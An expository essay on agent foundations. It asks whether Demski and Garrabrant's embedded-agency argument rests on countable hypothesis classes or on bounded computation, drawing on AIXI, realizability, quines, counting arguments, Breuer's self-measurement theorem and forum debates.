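# Does the embedded-agency argument depend on countability or on bounded computation?

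## What does the embedded-agency argument claim, and what does it assume?

Embedded agency is a topic in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it takes for a system to hold beliefs, pursue goals and make choices. An embedded agent is part of the world that it models and acts on, as every person and robot is. The standard theories of rational choice mostly describe a dualistic agent, which stands outside its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the best-known account of the difference in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper that grew out of a series of illustrated posts from 2018.

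Demski and Garrabrant's central claim is that an agent inside its world cannot reason about that world as a classical Bayesian agent would. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, and updates those probabilities by a fixed rule as observations come in. Demski and Garrabrant describe their work as an informal survey of obstacles. It has few theorems and no list of premises, and readers have been unsure what the claim depends on. It might depend on the agent's finite memory, its limited computing time, or a restriction to countable sets of hypotheses, meaning sets whose members can be listed as first, second, third and so on.

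### Alexei, Emmy and AIXI

The exposition uses two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold every game he might be playing in his mind in full. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows how each one would respond to any input. He also doesn't need to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change him.

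Emmy's environment is the real world, which contains her, and her choice is one more fact about it. Embedded agents, as Demski and Garrabrant describe them, have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these features overlap, but use them to divide the subject into four problems. The one that matters most here is how an agent can model a world that contains it. The other three concern choice, trust in successors and conflict between an agent's own parts. In a well-known puzzle about choice, an agent that reasons about its own source code takes five dollars when it could have ten.

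For agents like Alexei an exact theory exists. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that maximises expected reward under a prior over all computable environments, where computable means that some program produces the environment's behaviour in finite time, with no limit on how long that is. At step $k$ of an interaction that ends at step $m$, AIXI chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

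The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program, and $q$ is a program that stands for one possible environment. The last sum includes every program that would respond to the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ with exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ in question. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, which is the chance of writing the program by flipping coins. AIXI learns only by excluding programs that fail to reproduce the past from this sum. The bracket adds up future rewards. The alternating sums average over what the environment may do, and the maxima reflect the assumption that the agent will keep choosing well.

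Suppose that only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the shorter program gives one unit of reward for pressing left, the longer one gives the same for pressing right, and the choice affects no other rewards, AIXI presses left.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write the same kind of prior in another form that shows more clearly where countability comes in. They number the possible environments and give the $i$-th a positive weight, such as $1/(i(i+1))$. These weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1. The resulting prior is the same as the one from coin-flipped programs, up to a constant factor.

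AIXI itself is not on the list, because no program can carry out the calculation in its formula. That would require settling which programs ever produce a given output, which no program can do. Demski and Garrabrant therefore speak of an agent made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that if an embedded AIXI has to predict a history that includes its own actions, the process that generates the history lies outside AIXI's hypothesis class, the set of environments to which its prior gives weight.

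### Realizability

AIXI then does not satisfy realizability, the assumption that the prior $w$ assigns positive probability to the true environment $\mu$, or $w(\mu) > 0$. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and then rescales, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees.

Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads one third of the time and that it lands heads two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. Because the coin is fair, the odds never settle, and the agent repeatedly swings between being almost sure of one false hypothesis and being almost sure of the other. Demski and Garrabrant list endless oscillation of this kind among the problems that can arise without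 realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities, bad estimates of averages and hidden variables, and failure to identify causes. One guarantee remains, which limits how much worse the agent predicts than the best hypothesis in its class.

The position is weaker for actions. Demski and Garrabrant cite two results in AIXI's favour, and both assume realizability. The first is that AIXI gets the greatest expected reward if the environment really is drawn from AIXI's own prior, which is close to true by definition. The second is that a modified AIXI, which randomises its actions in a particular way, does as well as possible in the long run in any environment that a program with access to random bits can generate. They do not know how AIXI fares in other environments. Its formula is still well defined there, because realizability is a relation between the prior and the world, and the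 true environment does not appear in the formula.

Other researchers treat the loss as serious. In a later essay, excerpted in MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020), Demski wrote that a Bayesian without a specially chosen prior relies on realizability for its beliefs to converge (settle down). In episode *14* (2022) of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Vanessa Kosoy explained that she and her collaborators had developed an alternative to Bayesian theory for cases where one cannot assume that the environment is in the hypothesis class.

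Game theorists call realizability a "grain of truth" when the environment contains other agents. A prior has a grain of truth if it gives those agents' true behaviour positive probability. Demski and Garrabrant regard this as the harder condition, because assuming it can lead to a contradiction when agents predict one another. In ordinary machine learning, realizability may be unrealistic, but one can usually assume it without contradiction.

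### Three claims and four lines of reasoning

The chapter on world-models, which the institute also keeps online as MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, opens with three things that an agent larger than its environment can do:

- carry an exact model of that environment;
- work out what would follow from every action open to it;
- where it is unsure what the environment is like, keep every possibility in view at once, as Bayesian uncertainty requires.

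According to the chapter, an embedded agent can do none of these, "at least not in any straightforward way". That qualification, and the words "exact" and "every", make the claims much weaker than a proof of impossibility. An embedded agent may well have a rough model of its surroundings and of itself. One reader asked whether the agent could simply run a low-resolution simulation of its own behaviour. Another replied that it would then have to reason approximately about the results of its own computations, which is one of the problems the chapter leaves open.

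Four separate lines of reasoning stand behind the three claims, and the chapter moves between them without always marking the change.

The first part of the argument is about storage. The agent is part of its environment, so a fully detailed model of the environment must include a fully detailed model of the agent, which alone would take up as much room as the agent does. As MIRI puts it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head". This reasoning involves no probabilities, and it assumes that an exact description must be as large as the thing it describes. One reader tried to explain why size should matter for success by citing Conant and Ashby's theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But the version the reader quoted requires only that the regulator's behaviour represent the obstacles it faces, which is a much weaker requirement than storing a complete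 copy of the world.

Self-reference causes a different problem, which does not depend on the size of the world or of the agent's memory. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. The problem remains even if the road can only go left or right, so that one bit describes its route, and the mapmaker has far more memory than that. If the map shows left, the builders go right, and vice versa. No definite map can be accurate, because the builders react to it. Players of rock-paper-scissors face the same difficulty when they try to outguess one another. The usual solution is to randomise. Reflective oracles extend this solution to agents who learn. They are imagined devices that answer questions about machines which themselves use the oracles.

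A third line of argument concerns logical omniscience. A classical Bayesian knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but no real reasoner does. This limitation impairs even ordinary learning from evidence, because Bayes's rule requires the probability of the observation under each hypothesis. An agent that cannot work out what a hypothesis implies cannot tell how much the observation supports it.

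Demski and Garrabrant concede that, depending on how one defines the terms, an agent smaller than the world might still contain the right model of it. It might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to infer their consequences only very approximately. In the same way, the rules of chess fit on a page even though the tree of games that follows from them is too large to write down. This concession is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where Emmy cannot store "a single valid hypothesis" about how the world works. If the concession is right, she may be able to store one and still be unable to use it as a Bayesian would. The first of the three claims then loses much of its force, and the argument depends more on the second.

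The fourth line of argument is the loss of realizability. In their overview, Demski and Garrabrant attribute this loss to size. They argue that a model that fits inside the agent is too small to be the true universe, so the true universe is not among the agent's hypotheses. This step is questionable, given what they concede about physics and initial conditions. An agent that can write down the true laws can also give them positive probability, so realizability holds in the formal sense, although the agent cannot calculate what the laws predict. The chapter also reaches the same conclusion in a different way for beliefs about mathematics. No computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so a computable prior over mathematical facts contains no fully correct hypothesis, however large the computer.

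### What "bounded" and "unbounded" can mean

Readers of this literature can easily confuse four restrictions. The first three limit what an agent can do, and the last limits what its prior covers.

| Restriction | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Finite memory | The length of anything the agent can store | Any amount of running time, though a machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states and must eventually halt or repeat itself |
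| Limited time | The number of steps before the agent must act | A store of any size, most of which the agent has no time to read |
| Computability | Tasks to those that some program completes | Any finite amount of memory and time, however large |
| Countable hypothesis class | The environments to which the prior gives weight | Any computing power in the agent, and uncomputable environments among the hypotheses |

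From here on, a bounded agent is one with a fixed limit on its memory and on its time per decision. Computability is a much weaker restriction. Perfect chess, for example, is computable. According to *Unbounded analysis*, an article on this field's methods, Claude Shannon described in 1950 how a machine could play perfectly by searching the entire tree of legal moves, which is finite. A real machine, Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov only 47 years later, and doing so required several new ideas.

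The class of computable environments is countable because every program is a finite text, and all finite texts can be listed by length and then alphabetically. But a countable class can also include uncomputable environments. Programs that can consult an oracle, an imagined device that answers questions no program can answer, are also finite texts, so the environments they generate form such a class. An uncountable class doesn't always require a large memory. A statistician who starts with equal credence in every possible bias of a coin has as many hypotheses as there are real numbers between 0 and 1, but can update all of them by counting heads and tails.

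"Unbounded" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean endless memory, endless time or an oracle. A machine that runs forever with a fixed memory eventually repeats itself. An agent with endless memory but a fixed time per decision can't use most of that memory before it has to act. Endless time and memory together give a Turing machine, which can finish running any program that halts but cannot decide, for every program, whether it halts. Deciding that requires an oracle, or what *Hypercomputer*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, calls a hypercomputer, an imaginary device that answers questions no finite computer can answer, however large. Such devices come in levels, since a machine with an oracle for ordinary programs cannot decide which machines of its own kind halt. AIXI needs a hypercomputer. Its relative AIXI-tl considers only programs up to a set length and running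 time, so it would need a finite but absurdly large computer, as Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* notes.

Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines rationality by way of an agent "much, much bigger" than the environment it learns about. Their objection is not that AIXI is impractical or that the real world might be uncomputable. They compare themselves to a theorist who studies an abstract model to understand a phenomenon and does not mind that nobody could run it. Yet they also count it as a major limitation of agents with reflective oracles that these agents need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs. Limited computing power is therefore relevant at some points in their discussion but not at others.

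A commenter on the chapter suggested why the gap between agent and hypotheses recurs. A rule that searches through all the strategies some kind of agent can carry out, and follows the best, usually lies outside that set of strategies. In AIXI's method of prediction, the strategies are computable but the rule is not. In logical induction, a theory of mathematical uncertainty by Garrabrant and others, the strategies run in polynomial time but the rule takes longer. On this view, uncomputability is the most famous case of a gap that appears at more than one level of computing power.

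Researchers disagree about whether more computing power would help at all. *Unbounded analysis* claims that even with unlimited computing power, there is no known solution once the boundary between agent and environment is permeable, so that the agent's own actions can change how it thinks or destroy its hardware. Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful. They consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to embeddedness, but see a serious limitation in the fact that the model is still computationally unbounded.

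### The question about countability

A reader raised the doubt about countable sets in notes posted under *Embedded World-Models*, the copy of the chapter on the forum LessWrong, after reading two thirds of it. The reader found the article too vague, and thought its three claims about what an embedded agent cannot do "may not be necessarily true" and rested on unclear assumptions. The reader added that the whole article "assumes countable probability spaces", even before it reaches AIXI, and asked why, and how one would define realizability for an uncountable space.

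Taken literally, the remark is slightly wrong. AIXI's class of hypotheses, the programs, is countable, but its prior comes from an infinite sequence of coin flips, and there are uncountably many such sequences, as there are uncountably many infinite histories of observations. With that correction, the reader has a point. The chapter never states a restriction to countable classes, but its definition of realizability, which requires the true environment to have nonzero probability in the prior, is suited to such classes. The statistician with the coin gives every exact value of the bias a probability of zero, so under this definition realizability fails for every coin, including those whose bias the statistician will learn to any desired accuracy.

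The reader's two complaints need separate answers, though. Countability matters to the third claim, about holding every way the world could be, and to the realizability supposed to go with it. The argument from size and the story of the road map contain no prior, so a different kind of prior can affect them only if it also changes how much the agent has to store or how the world responds to the agent's predictions.

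## Is a part of the world too small to model the whole?

The argument from storage is the easiest of the four to test, because it only requires counting states. Suppose a world consists of 4 bits, and the first 2 are the agent. The world has $2^4 = 16$ possible states and the agent has $2^2 = 4$. To model the world exactly whichever state it is in, the agent would need a different state of its own for each of the 16. Instead, each of the agent's 4 states occurs in 4 different states of the world, one for each setting of the 2 bits outside the agent.

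The same reasoning works for any finite sizes. If an agent has $a$ bits and the rest of the world has $b$ bits, the agent has $2^a$ possible states and the world has $2^{a+b}$, so each agent state is shared by $2^b$ worlds. Even with one outside bit, the agent has too few states to represent each world with a different one. This count doesn't depend on how fast the agent computes or what probabilities it assigns.

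Counting shows that no agent can be right in every world that might contain it, but an agent may still be right about the world it lives in. Suppose the agent treats its own 2 bits as a claim about the whole world, under the rule that the outer bits are the same as the inner ones. In state 01, it claims that the world is 0101. The agent's claim is false in 12 of the 16 worlds. In the other 4 (0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111) it is true, and the agent has a correct and complete model of a world twice its own size, including itself.

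### Copies and descriptions

The 2-bit agent succeeds in those 4 worlds because a rule supplies the information its memory can't hold. MIRI's argument that a self-model correct in every detail would be as big as the agent itself does not account for such rules. The argument is sound if a model is a copy, with a separate counterpart for each part of the original. A copy of a 2-bit agent takes 2 bits, which leaves no memory for modeling the rest of the world. The copy would also be part of the agent, so it would have to contain a smaller copy of itself, and so on without end.

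A description is a text from which one can derive the state of a thing, given the rules for reading the text. "A one followed by a million zeros" describes a string of 1,000,001 digits in seven words. Since a description can be much shorter or much longer than the thing it describes, the size of the world alone does not determine how much room a description of it needs. The counting argument supports "An agent can't fit inside its own head" for finite agents if the sentence is about copies. A claim about descriptions needs a further argument, and it doesn't hold for computer programs, which can contain descriptions of themselves.

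### Programs that contain their own text

A quine is a program that prints its own text in full without looking the text up in a file. Tychonievich (2012) traces the word to Douglas Hofstadter, who coined it in honour of the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Quine had studied sentences that refer to themselves indirectly. His best-known example is "'Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation' yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation", which manages to be about itself without the words "this sentence". A short quine in the programming language Python uses the same device:

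```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, with a gap, marked `%r`, where the template itself belongs. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which matches the two lines above exactly. (In the template, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign.) The program avoids an endless regress because it uses the stored text twice, as the pattern for the output and as the material that fills the gap, so the template doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself.

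Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 extends this from printing to any computation. For any computable procedure $g(p, x)$ that takes a program text $p$ and an input $x$, there is a program $e$ that gives the same result as $g(e, x)$ on every input $x$. A programmer can therefore write a program as if it had access to its own full text, and some ordinary program will do the same thing.

The construction takes two steps. For any program text $p$, let $d(p)$ be the text of a program that, given $x$, runs $p$ on the pair $(p, x)$. Then let $q$ be a program that, given a pair $(p, x)$, computes $g(d(p), x)$. The program $e = d(q)$ has the required property:

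$$e(x) = q(q, x) = g(d(q), x) = g(e, x)$$

For instance, if $g$ adds the number of characters in $p$ to $x$, then $e$ is a program that adds its own length to any number it receives.

Demski and Garrabrant use this technique themselves in their puzzle about the five and ten dollars, where the agent and the universe are two short programs that refer to each other's source code by quining. The agent reasons about the exact text of the whole universe, including its own text, and still goes wrong because of what it proves about its own choice. The sentence about heads therefore can't mean that an agent is unable to think about its own program or its universe's program.

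### Is the source code enough?

Readers on LessWrong have argued about how much of itself a quine represents. The dispute began with an essay that claimed an agent cannot represent itself completely, since it would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on. One reader called this obviously false and cited quines. A critic replied that a quine reproduces only its source code and omits the contents of the machine's registers and main memory and the voltages in its circuits. The first reader thought this objection would count against any self-model, because one can always ask for finer detail, down to the quarks.

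Still, the critic gave a good example, a neural network that fails at a task. The code fixes how the artificial neurons behave and learn, but the reason for the failure probably lies in the trained network, which the machine holds in memory. The program could examine a snapshot of its memory, but it would then be examining a past version of itself.

Another participant suggested running the program on dedicated hardware, with no outside input, so that it could recover its past states by simulating itself from the start. This would work in principle. If a machine starts from a known state, follows a fixed program and receives no input, then the program text and the number of steps taken determine everything in its memory. After a year at a billion steps per second, the step count fits in 55 bits, which together with the program text describe the machine's full state, even if its memory holds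 many gigabytes.

To expand the description in the ordinary way, the machine would need room for a second copy of its memory. The scheme also works only without input. Once a camera or microphone is attached, the description has to include the sensor's data, and if the signal has no pattern, each bit of input adds about one bit to the description. An embedded agent constantly receives input from its surroundings.

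The exchange also helpfully distinguished access from representation. An agent may be able to look up the state of any small part of itself whenever it wants, yet never represent all of its parts at once. It might also build a complete replica of itself outside its body and consult that, but MIRI's sentence is about what is in the agent's head, and the replica would not be.

### Nesov's objection to "and thus smaller"

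Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, has objected more directly to the argument from size. adamShimi (2020) had written in *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* that a perfect model of the world would have to represent itself without end and so could not be exact. Nesov replied that this sounded like an argument against the existence of quines. adamShimi then proposed instead that an agent inside the world is only a part of it "and thus smaller", so an exact model would not fit. Nesov thought the error was in the words "and thus smaller".

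Nesov asked whether the world or the agent is smaller in an example with two programs, $A$ and $A'$, which have different texts but behave identically. The agent is $A$, and correctly identifies itself as $A$. The world is a program $W(A')$, in which $A'$ occupies the agent's place and the text of $A$ does not appear. $A'$ can't contain the whole of $W(A')$, because $W(A')$ contains $A'$ and more, but $A$ can. For example, if $A'$ is 100 characters long and $W(A')$ is 1,000, $A$ could be 1,200 characters long and consist of the full text of the world plus some code for using it.

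$A'$ might be a simple rule to press a button whenever a lamp is on. $A$ might be an elaborate planner that consults $W(A')$, works out what pressing the button would lead to, and presses it in exactly the same circumstances. The planner need not know at the start that it is equivalent to the simple rule. Finding this out would help it, because it would then know which part of the world-program its choices determine, but no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Nesov argued more broadly that any program has countless equivalent texts of very different lengths, so one can't say whether an agent is smaller than its world without specifying which texts to compare. He concluded that being inside the world does not force an agent to give up realizability, and that one could probably study all the puzzles of embedded agency in worlds that are finite programs.

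When adamShimi defended himself by quoting MIRI's passage about heads, Nesov called the passage "sloppy" but granted that its qualifier "in every detail" makes some difference. His own example does not model the agent in every detail. $W(A')$ correctly describes everything the agent does, but not how it does it. A machine that runs $A$ must hold 1,200 characters of program, whereas $W(A')$ describes a machine that holds 100, so its predictions will fail if someone opens the machine and reads its memory. By the recursion theorem, $A$ can instead compute the text of $W(A)$, the world with $A$'s own text in the agent's place. That description is also correct about the agent's interior, although the machine may not have room to expand it.

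Another commenter in the thread, johnswentworth, described his own world-model in similar terms. He is part of the world, so the model has to contain a model of him, and hence a copy of itself. He would write it as a quine in the form of a causal model. Because he is "too small" to expand all of it, he has to evaluate it lazily, working out only the parts that a particular question requires. It then matters which questions he can answer and how quickly, so the difficulty becomes computing the model's consequences rather than storing it.

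### How far can one compress a world?

These examples all use worlds with short descriptions, and most possible worlds have none. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits. The number of descriptions shorter than $N-k$ bits is $1 + 2 + 4 + \cdots + 2^{N-k-1} = 2^{N-k} - 1$. Since each description picks out at most one string, the share of strings with a description that short is less than

$$\frac{2^{N-k}}{2^N} = \frac{1}{2^k}$$

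Therefore, among strings of any given length, fewer than 1 in 1,000 has a description that saves more than 10 bits, and fewer than 1 in a million has one that saves more than 20. If an agent has room for a description of up to 100 bits and its world is 200 bits, fewer than 1 in $2^{99}$ of the possible worlds have a description that fits.

An agent can't avoid the limit by using a more compact language. Even if the language had a one-letter name for the actual world, the agent would have to store a dictionary spelling out what that letter means.

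The limit is a serious obstacle if all arrangements of bits are equally likely, but then no agent of any size could learn to predict anything, because each bit would be a fair coin flip regardless of earlier bits. A commenter on MIRI's chapter, defending general theories of intelligence against a different criticism, pointed out that most bit-strings would look or sound like white noise and that no method can compress them. People routinely compress photographs and recordings, which contain a great deal of structure because the world they come from does.

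The length of the shortest description of the actual world is an empirical question. The known laws of physics are short, but nobody knows how much information the initial conditions contain. If some events are truly random, an exact description of history must also list their outcomes, so it grows as long as such events occur. A Bayesian hypothesis can be much shorter because it only has to give the right probability for each outcome. For example, "the coin is fair" is a complete and correct hypothesis about a coin, however many times it is tossed. Randomness is therefore an obstacle to modeling the world's history exactly, but it does not stop a small agent from having a true hypothesis.

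### Infinite memory

The counting argument depends on the agent and the world being finite. An infinite set can be matched one to one with a part of itself. For example, pairing each whole number $n$ with $2n$ matches all the whole numbers with the even ones, with none left over in either set. The mathematician Richard Dedekind used this property to define infinite sets.

The same pairing lets part of a world hold a copy of the whole. Let the world be an endless row of cells numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each holding one bit, and let the agent be the even-numbered cells. Suppose cell $2n$ always holds the same bit as cell $n$. Cell 3 lies outside the agent, and cell 6 copies it. Cell 12 copies cell 6, cell 24 copies cell 12, and so on. The agent therefore contains an exact copy of the entire world, including the agent and the copy.

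In an essay added to *The World and the Individual* (1899), the philosopher Josiah Royce described a similar arrangement, a perfect map of England laid out on English ground. The map is part of England, so it has to show itself, and the map within the map has to do the same. Royce saw no contradiction in this and used it to illustrate an actual infinity. On physical ground, the series would soon end. England is roughly 600 kilometres long, so at a scale of 1 to 1,000 the map would be 600 metres long. The maps inside it would measure 60 centimetres, 0.6 millimetres, 0.6 micrometres and 0.6 nanometres, the last only a few atoms across.

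A reader of "Embedded Agency" made the same objection with fractals, shapes that may contain exact miniature duplicates of themselves. The reader thought that an agent could in principle hold a perfectly detailed representation of a world larger than itself, and that MIRI's passage about heads was therefore a poor motivation for what might well be a real problem. Another reader replied that computers have finite memory and that the passage presumably assumes a finite number of states. With infinite sets, one set can be smaller than another in the sense of being a proper part of it, without having fewer points. The miniature is related to the whole fractal in this way.

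The reply is right, and it shows that "An agent can't fit inside its own head", read as a claim about copies, assumes finite memory. Whether the sets are countable makes no difference, since halving every distance pairs each of the uncountably many points of a line segment with a point of a segment half as long.

Once the odd-numbered cells have their values, however, the copying rule determines all the others, so an agent that copies its world in this way can't hold a plan, or even a mistake, that isn't already a copy of something outside it. If a disturbance flips cell 2, the bits in cells 4, 8, 16 and so on must all flip at the same moment, or the copy will be out of date. In a world where influences take time to travel, the copy would always lag behind.

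### What an observer can tell from its own state

If the copying rule is removed and every cell can vary independently, there can be two worlds that differ only in cell 1, which lies outside the agent. The agent's state, including its memories and beliefs, is the same in both, so the agent cannot tell which world it is in. Infinite memory doesn't help. It gives the agent enough states to assign a different one to every possible world, but the state the agent is in still doesn't depend on cell 1.

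In symbols, let $R(s)$ be the agent's part of a world-state $s$. Whatever the agent believes is some function $B$ of its own state. If $s$ and $s'$ are different worlds with $R(s) = R(s')$, then

$$B(R(s)) = B(R(s'))$$

The philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer gave the careful version of this argument in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995). He proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result applies to both classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or randomly.

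Two later physics papers restate the theorem. *Relational Quantum Measurements, Information and State Collapse* explains that a measurement maps the states of the measured system to states of the observer. When an observer measures from inside, the observer's state is the part of the whole system's state that belongs to the observer, so the observer cannot distinguish two states of the whole that agree on this part. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) adds that at least one such pair exists for every nontrivial combination of an observer and an outside system. In the classical case, it attributes this to the observer having fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole.

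That explanation is natural for finite systems, but the example with infinitely many cells shows that the theorem doesn't depend on a shortage of room. It assumes only that the world allows something outside the observer to change while the observer stays the same. This assumption fails in the world with the copying rule if the rule is a law of nature, because cell 1 then can't change unless cell 2 changes with it, so the agent's state fixes everything else. "Nontrivial" has to exclude such worlds.

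Quantum systems also require a rule for extracting the observer's state from the state of the whole. Breuer used the partial trace, a standard operation that averages over everything outside the observer. One consequence is that observers can't measure the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen (EPR) quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system.

The theorem is about present states, so it does not rule out an observer having a complete record at noon of the system's state at eleven, as long as different states at eleven left different traces. But the state at noon includes that record and would need its own measurement. If the observer is finite, the counting argument also applies to the past, since an agent with 4 states can tell at most 4 earlier states apart. An observer outside the system does not face Breuer's limit, but no such observer exists when the system is the whole universe.

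Breuer's theorem doesn't rule out Bayesian reasoning, because a Bayesian agent doesn't need to distinguish every possible world. It can divide its probability among the worlds it can't tell apart. In the 4-bit world, if all 16 states were initially equally likely, an agent in state 01 should give a probability of 1/4 to each of the four worlds that begin with 01. The true world is one of them, so realizability holds. The agent has no room to write out four probabilities, but a simple rule that they are all equal is enough to specify them.

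The theorem limits how far observation can narrow down the possibilities. Alexei may face a similar limit while he plays, since parts of the game may be off the screen, but a big enough screen would show him the whole game. Anything added to Emmy, however, also becomes part of the system she is trying to measure.

### Does an agent need an exact model?

The reader of MIRI's chapter who appealed to Conant and Ashby's good-regulator theorem concluded from it that an agent will act worse than it could unless its model is isomorphic to the world, meaning that the two match part for part.

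Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication, published the theorem in 1970. In their set-up, a system is in some state $s$, a regulator responds with an action $r$, and $s$ and $r$ together determine an outcome $z$. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, so it minimises the entropy

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z)$$

where $p(z)$ is the probability of outcome $z$. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state with the same action. Its actions are therefore a function of the system's states, and this is the sense in which the regulator is a "model" of the system.

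The proof depends on the fact that entropy falls when probability moves from a rarer outcome to a more common one. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to a common outcome and sometimes one that leads to a rarer outcome. Always taking the first action in that state would move probability to the more common outcome and so lower the entropy. For example, two outcomes with probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of about 0.97 bits, which falls to about 0.88 bits at 70% and 30%. A best regulator therefore never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Mixing actions that lead to the same outcome has no benefit, so the simplest regulator doesn't do that either.

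A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees and off at 20 or above satisfies the theorem's definition of a model. If its sensor distinguishes 200 temperatures, the thermostat sorts them into two groups and responds the same way to every temperature within a group. The theorem therefore doesn't require the regulator to store a part-for-part copy of the room, and it gives no reason to think that an agent smaller than its world must act badly.

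More recently, Richens, Everitt and Abel proved in *General agents need world models* that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They also showed how to extract the model from the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. To perform better or reach more complex goals, the agent has to learn a more accurate model. Their theorem is a much better argument for world models than the good-regulator theorem, but it still allows an agent with modest goals to make do with a rough model.

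Researchers who design simulated worlds for testing AI agents have asked how small a world-model can be without the agent noticing any difference. One of their examples is a robot with a deck of cards. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only the colour of the top card. A model that tracks the order of all 52 cards has $52!$ states, or about $8 \times 10^{67}$. But as long as the robot shuffles before the deck comes round again, the chance that the next card is red depends only on how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. After 10 red cards and 5 black ones, for example, 16 of the remaining 37 cards are red, so the chance is 16/37. A model that tracks only these two numbers needs at most $27 \times 27 = 729$ states, and a robot limited to these actions and observations could not tell it from the full model, however intelligent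 the robot was.

The general method is to merge states that lead to the same predictions. For models whose state the agent could work out from its own actions and observations, this always produces a single smallest model. Two agents with the same actions and observations may imagine very different worlds behind what they see, but removing everything that doesn't affect their predictions leaves the same model. Even the smallest model may have infinitely many states.

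These small models only partly suit an embedded agent. They assume a fixed list of actions and observations, which is the boundary between agent and environment that Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent, lacks. The designer who reduced $52!$ states to 729 also knew that the robot was handling a deck of cards, but an embedded agent has to find its small model without ever having the large one.

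An agent may also need to model its own interior. adamShimi asked why a world-model couldn't treat the agent itself as a black box. johnswentworth answered that the agent would still need to know how its outputs depend on its inputs to predict anything its actions affect. He also wanted the model to be able to learn from evidence about the agent's interior, as when someone sees a scan of their own brain, and a model that treats the brain as a black box can't do that. So how much of itself an agent needs to model depends on how much of itself it can observe and how much the rest of the world responds to its inner workings.

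According to MIRI's chapter, an embedded agent will use simplified models, and how it should use them is an open problem. An agent smaller than its world has to think in terms of tables and chairs rather than atoms. It needs several models at different levels of detail and a way to decide when to switch to a more accurate one. These models don't fit together neatly and may contradict one another. A contradiction might be harmless, because the simpler model is known to be an approximation, or it might mean that one of the models needs revision. The chapter says standard probability theory has no good account of how to distinguish these cases.

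A reader added that the alternatives need not differ in accuracy. One model might group people by family, another by organisation and a third by ideology, and none is a more detailed version of the others. The reader suggested that an agent could keep its values in the model where it first defined them and add new models alongside it. This might help with what MIRI calls an ontological crisis, in which the things an agent values turn out not to appear in its better models of the world.

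## Does the argument need a countable set of hypotheses?

Countability enters the embedded-agency argument through realizability, because a prior can give positive probability to only countably many rival hypotheses. Their probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 10 of them can have probability 1/10 or more, and in general at most $n$ can have probability $1/n$ or more. We can therefore list the hypotheses with probability at least 1/2, then add those with at least 1/3, and so on, adding finitely many at each step. The list includes every hypothesis with positive probability, because every positive number is at least $1/n$ for some $n$.

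If the hypothesis class is uncountable, every prior assigns zero probability to all but countably many of its members. The reader of MIRI's chapter asked how to define realizability for such a class. The answer depends on what purpose positive probability serves and whether a weaker condition would also serve it.

The countable set contains hypotheses, each of which can cover uncountably many histories. AIXI uses the Solomonoff prior, which generates programs by coin flips. MIRI explains that a program can use the flips after its own text as a source of randomness. One such program copies each remaining flip to the output. It represents the hypothesis that the observations are tosses of a fair coin, and it has positive probability. That probability is spread over uncountably many infinite sequences, and any particular sequence of $n$ tosses gets only $2^{-n}$ of it, which shrinks to zero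 as $n$ grows. If the coin is fair, realizability holds, even though the infinite history that occurs almost certainly had a prior probability of zero.

### What a positive probability guarantees

Statisticians often score forecasts by log loss. A forecaster who gave probability $q$ to what then happened loses $-\log_2 q$ bits, so the loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for 1/8, and zero for a probability of 1. Losses over time add up to $-\log_2$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence of observations.

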